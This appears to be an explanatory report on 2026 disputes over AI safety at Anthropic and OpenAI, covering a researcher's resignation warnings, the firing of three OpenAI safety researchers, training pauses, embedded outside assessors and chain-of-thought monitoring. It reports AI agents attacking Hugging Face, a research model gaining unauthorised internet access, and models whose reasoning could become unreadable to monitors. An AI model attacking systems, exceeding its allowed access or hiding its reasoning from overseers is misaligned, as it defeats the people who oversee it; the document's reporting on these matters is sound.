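He said OpenAI staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to Nolan, he said Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press. He called entering the final stage of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company’s Slack", according to The Washington Times (2026).

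Two team leads at Anthropic backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, though it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He said many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

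Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the fear existed and that there was no solution. Neither is known to have endorsed Coxon's conclusion that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and both stayed at the company.

Marks also wrote that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the usual picture of worried researchers and complacent bosses is backwards, at least on the size of the danger. This could be because senior people see unreleased models and know about incidents that others don't. Many of them also joined early, when the company attracted mainly people who already feared AI, while later recruits may have come for the pay or the interesting work. But Marks gave no figures, and because he leads a safety team, he probably talks most to senior people who care about safety. He attributed the wish to slow down to "many" staff, but didn't say whether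 it also rises with seniority.

### What the critics said

Many replies concerned the lack of detail. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted documents, examples of leaders ignoring warnings, and proposals that legislators could use. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information or specific wrongdoing.

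This is true, but it matters less for some of his claims than for others. Without more evidence, nobody can check what executives say in private. But people can assess the charge that Anthropic is racing from public sources, because Amodei has published the company's reasons for staying at the front. Coxon mainly disputed that strategy, which people can judge without proof of misconduct.

Others disputed the danger of extinction itself. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

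Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some people suspected Anthropic of stirring up fear to advertise its technology before the listing. Coxon is unlikely to have taken part in this, because he left two months before his equity would have vested and so gave up a stake in the company just as it was about to go public. The suspicion is harder to rule out for people who still own shares. But David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, responded to the uproar by calling for the listing to wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, and a company promoting its shares would not want that delay.

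Coxon was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, along with Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was sending the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to appear only after the council speaker's office warned that it could compel them. One bill under discussion would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports, but it would do little for someone like Coxon, who had not accused either company of breaking a law.

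### The same fears, different burdens of proof

Coxon and Amodei seem to largely agree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and believes companies could lose control of their models. The two may also largely agree about coordination. Coxon thought recent incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and Amodei proposed such agreements a few days later.

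Coxon and Amodei differ more clearly about what to do when nobody is sure. Coxon wrote that speeding ahead to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Amodei places the burden of proof on the case for stopping. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Even if they agreed on every fact, and both saw a 70% chance that staying in the race is the best course, they could reach opposite conclusions. Coxon would say stop if he required 95% confidence to go on, while Amodei would carry on if his threshold for stopping was that the course was more likely wrong than right.

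That is a difference of values, partly about who has the right to take the risk. Coxon objected to any private company making that decision. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and wants laws that would bind his own company, but he continues to build AI in the meantime.

Differences in belief and position also contribute to the disagreement. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, most people would see it as crying wolf. Someone who shared all his values but expected the world to take notice could favour a pause. Amodei is also responsible for thousands of employees and, since November, for public shareholders. Coxon could act on his doubts by leaving, but Amodei would have to change the direction of a company worth about $1 trillion.

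The agreement between Anthropic's staff and Amodei is also less informative than it looks. He leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Employees who have heard his reasoning twice a month for years may sincerely repeat it without having reached it on their own, and people who found it unconvincing were less likely to join.

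Anthropic's staff and leadership may also disagree about how much power AI should eventually have. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, the chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, even where giving up self-determination would make society safer or more efficient. Yet in February he had said that people would want to turn some life-critical decisions over to AI, so he may object more to the description than to every example. Mills relied on unnamed people and does not say how many employees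 hold the view. If the report is accurate, some staff would give AI more authority than Amodei publicly supports.

### What Anthropic did next

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) criticised people who called for extreme action on AI without the evidence to justify it. In September, the weekend after Coxon resigned, he called for a slowdown himself and promised outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how they were trained.

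On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received this access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei compared such evaluators to supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. But METR can tell the public if the company breaks a commitment, which would have been useful at OpenAI, where outsiders never learned how much computing power the Superalignment team received.

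On 30 November, in an essay that also asked Congress to regulate the industry, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

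The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that they come from teams that advance frontier capabilities, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. They make up only about 2% of Anthropic's staff but are among the hardest to replace. Constantin adds that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. Because a delayed launch loses revenue immediately, this is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

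These steps do not restore the promise Anthropic made before 2026, when it said in advance what would make it stop. Its leadership now decides each time whether to wait and for how long, and could decide differently next time without breaking any commitment.

### Staff, incidents or politics?

Coxon's resignation probably didn't lead Amodei, his former chief executive, to call for a slowdown days later. Amodei is unlikely to have devised a three-step international plan in less than a week, and Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause in June.

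Amodei gave two other reasons. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. These reasons fit the timing well, even though a leader might prefer to credit his own judgement rather than pressure from his staff. They also explain why he changed his mind. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

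Anthropic and OpenAI acted at similar times, which suggests that they were responding to the same events. OpenAI paused some of its training first, after one of its models gained unauthorised internet access, and it brought in outside evaluators about a month after Anthropic did. If staff pressure were the main cause, Anthropic should have acted well before OpenAI, because its employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July statement on pacing.

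No incident directly caused the November delay, which Amodei described as proactive, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A more likely trigger was the company's recent conclusion that AI was dramatically accelerating its own research. Politics may also have influenced the decision, and almost certainly influenced how Amodei presented it. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in a federal law. A company that has already adopted a rule can more easily persuade legislators to impose it on competitors, and may avoid a harsher one.

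Staff still had some influence. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the July statement, although she doesn't say how she knows. Amodei also adopted its language, and linked to it when he set out his plan to pace the frontier. He had signed the statement, so his employees did not have to persuade him, but their signatures made it easier for him to tell investors and rivals that the people building AI wanted this.

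Anthropic's staff may have most of their influence before any dispute begins. Amodei says many people join the company because of its responsible practices. If Anthropic abandoned those practices too openly, it would find it harder to recruit and keep such people, even if nobody wrote a letter or resigned in public. This gives the leadership a standing reason to be cautious. Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause, perhaps because many of the staff had come to agree that it should not stop alone.

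## OpenAI, October 2026: three safety researchers dismissed

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working closely with outsiders. A few weeks earlier, in September, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had publicly backed some of Jacob Coxon's warnings and kept their jobs at Anthropic.

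The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In it they gave their version of events and made three requests.

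Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping a model's chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and overseers can search it for signs that the model means to cheat or evade control. Both helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that examined the attack from outside. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. She coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular.

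### The two accounts

OpenAI said on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not published details of the violations.

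| Issue | OpenAI | The researchers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to the press | Accuses them of mishandling information, but apparently not of talking to journalists | They were not the source of a September article in The Information about less monitorable models | Who the source was |
| Contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says this contact was his job, and the only reason OpenAI gave him | What he told METR, and what the rules then allowed |
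| Work with other companies | No public details | Balesni says he removed sensitive material and kept his managers informed | What he shared, and who approved it |
| An executive's email | No public details | Wang had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to end it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes | Whether OpenAI's records support her |
| A board-level memo | No public allegation | They have heard rumours that they shared one, but OpenAI never raised it with them | Whether anyone shared it |

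OpenAI's wording gives Korbak some support. The company told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no other reason, but it may still have had one.

The sharpest disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still writing the relevant policies while they worked. The policies in force that summer and Korbak's messages to METR, both of which OpenAI presumably has, would do much to settle this.

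OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish specifics, such as the privacy of the people involved. Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, which privacy doesn't explain, although fear of a lawsuit might. Balesni has invited OpenAI to send any specific concerns directly to the three researchers. He predicted that it would not, because he considers the stated reasons a pretext.

Even if all three broke a rule, OpenAI could have used that as a pretext, since it might have overlooked the same conduct in other employees. Wang describes an accident that many employers would forgive. But OpenAI says the three violated its policies more than once, and nobody outside the company can judge how serious the other violations were.

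Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, which would make this a conflict of values. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. If both sides are sincere, they may want much the same safety measures but disagree about who decides what outsiders can know.

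Karl Koch of AIWI argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-regulation. The dismissals illustrate his point even if OpenAI was right, because the public has only the company's word for what its investigation found. The Safety and Security Committee could ask to see the evidence, but it does not appear to have said whether it has done so.

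### Outside contacts and company secrets

Some safety work requires outsiders. An investigation of a company's accident is more credible if outsiders conduct it, but they need a knowledgeable insider to tell them which records exist and what they mean. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and their report showed how large the attack was and how far the AI agents had strayed from acceptable behaviour.

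Balesni's work on readable reasoning depended on other companies. A model might reason more efficiently in long strings of numbers that people can't read. A company that kept its models' reasoning in words could then fall behind a rival that didn't, so each would want assurances from the others. It is hard to negotiate such assurances without revealing something about what one's own company is building.

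That is also the information OpenAI has most reason to protect. A competitor could copy a new training technique soon after hearing about it, and a detailed account of a break-in could help other attackers. An honest, careful researcher may still misjudge which details a rival would find useful, so it is reasonable for a company to want a say before its researchers disclose anything.

Formal procedures can reconcile the two interests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their best internal models and much unpublished information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved what METR could disclose before the public report appeared. This process works well for a finished document but is less suited to the daily conversations that an urgent investigation requires. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI is apparently about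 such conversations.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had already fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that the firings followed an internal power struggle, and that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman.

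In an account discussed in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security needs. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive. He believed the real reason for his dismissal was his memo to the board about cybersecurity. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

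This account closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling confidential material. One explanation is that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics. Another is that safety researchers come into conflict with those rules more often because they have more reason to consult outsiders. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats product engineers who share comparable material.

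Korbak has a stronger defence than Aschenbrenner in one respect. Aschenbrenner chose to consult the three researchers, whereas OpenAI had made Korbak METR's technical contact.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI stopped training its best models in autumn 2026, which is some evidence that its leadership was not turning against safety. The company had already paused training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure computing environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Safety and alignment work was among the first it planned to move.

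OpenAI also introduced new automated monitoring, which should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. If everyone follows the procedure, a dangerous run should therefore continue for no more than about an hour after detection.

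OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described this second pause in its November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause ended on the day news of the dismissals broke, but there is no public evidence of a connection.

The pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, but they aren't evidence that it treated the three researchers fairly. Leaders badly shaken by a security failure might tighten control over models and employees at the same time, and might sincerely regard both as safety measures.

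### The request for embedded assessors

The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, before the dismissals, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

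The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation of what staff tell it |
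| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, and monitoring records | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
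| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work inside OpenAI with their own software | It writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

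These agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI staff at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access.

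OpenAI may have narrowed the access because of its dispute with the three researchers. But it had already insisted on some control over publication in September, so at least part of its caution predates the dispute. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and does not mention what Altman promised on 12 September. The outside auditor described in the accord is easier to provide than an outsider with an employee's level of access.

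Some limits on publication matter more than others. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers of either report should therefore be able to tell roughly how much is missing.

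The restriction on internal models is more serious, because some of the worst behaviour may appear in models that OpenAI never releases, and Transluce could not tell the public about it. But Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It also accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which leaves it freer to criticise.

Apollo's rule on conversations could matter most to staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against false rumours, but it also prevents Apollo from publishing a claim based only on an employee's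 testimony.

### The request for readable reasoning

In their second request, the researchers asked OpenAI and its competitors not to go ahead with developments that make models harder to monitor. They argued that the industry does not know how to develop models safely without monitoring them, and that monitoring is already becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor.

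OpenAI has since taken some useful steps. Apollo will test whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its controls. OpenAI also released data on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so it can help show whether a model's written reasoning is drifting from ordinary language.

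None of this commits OpenAI to rejecting a more powerful design because its reasoning is harder to read, and the company does not appear to have made such a commitment publicly. It might have defensible reasons. Readable reasoning can still mislead, since research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect the real reasons for its behavior. OpenAI's newer monitors inspect the written text and also the model's internal activity for every word or word fragment it produces. An OpenAI executive could therefore believe that losing some readability is acceptable. Korbak and his colleagues evidently don't, and more research on how well the new monitors work could narrow that disagreement.

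### The request for open exchange

The third request was for OpenAI to reaffirm its open culture and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The research leader's memo addressed the first part in general terms. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) had made a similar promise in January. The researchers complained that people no longer knew which conduct the company would tolerate, and repeating the promise doesn't make that clear.

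OpenAI does not appear to have published general rules on contact with outsiders since then, but the November agreements set some rules for contact with the four assessors. According to NPR, Apollo can speak freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. These rules are clearer than those Korbak says he worked under, but an employee who wants to criticise the company in confidence would probably have to go elsewhere.

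### How to measure a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. A simple test would be to count the safety concerns that staff raise internally before and after October. Suppose OpenAI's staff raised 40 concerns in September and 24 in November, while staff at a similar company raised 50 and then 45. The other company's 10% fall suggests that OpenAI's figure would have dropped to about 36 without the dismissals, so they may account for the further drop of 12.

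Even this comparison could mislead. OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced training for part of September and then tightened its security, so its staff may have had fewer problems to report. The share of concerns that staff raise anonymously would be a useful second measure, because it should rise if they have the same worries but are more afraid to raise them openly.

A survey could include direct questions about fear if it protected the people who answered. In one established method, each employee secretly tosses a coin, then answers "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If the question is "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern since October?" and 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have kept quiet. A "yes" doesn't show whether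 that particular person kept quiet. The coin toss also makes the estimate less precise, and with 300 answers the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

Researchers could not attribute the silence to the dismissals without also knowing how many people kept quiet before October, and nobody seems to have asked. Public behaviour offers only a rough baseline. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), published the day after news of the dismissals broke, relays a report that researchers at both companies were openly criticising their employers and had unusual influence over policy.

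There is little public evidence of a chilling effect since then. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they "could be next", and the three had presumably heard from former colleagues. But they gave no numbers, and people who believe they lost their jobs unfairly are likely to notice fear in others. When NPR reported criticism of the assessor agreements in November, the critics it quoted were Korbak, who had already left, and Von Arx, who works elsewhere. Current staff may have been afraid to comment, or NPR may not have asked them.

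There also appears to have been no mass protest on the researchers' behalf. The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the staff slogan of November 2023. Back then, employees feared for the whole company and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. In 2026, most employees could not know whether the three had broken the rules, so their silence could reflect fear, uncertainty or agreement with OpenAI.
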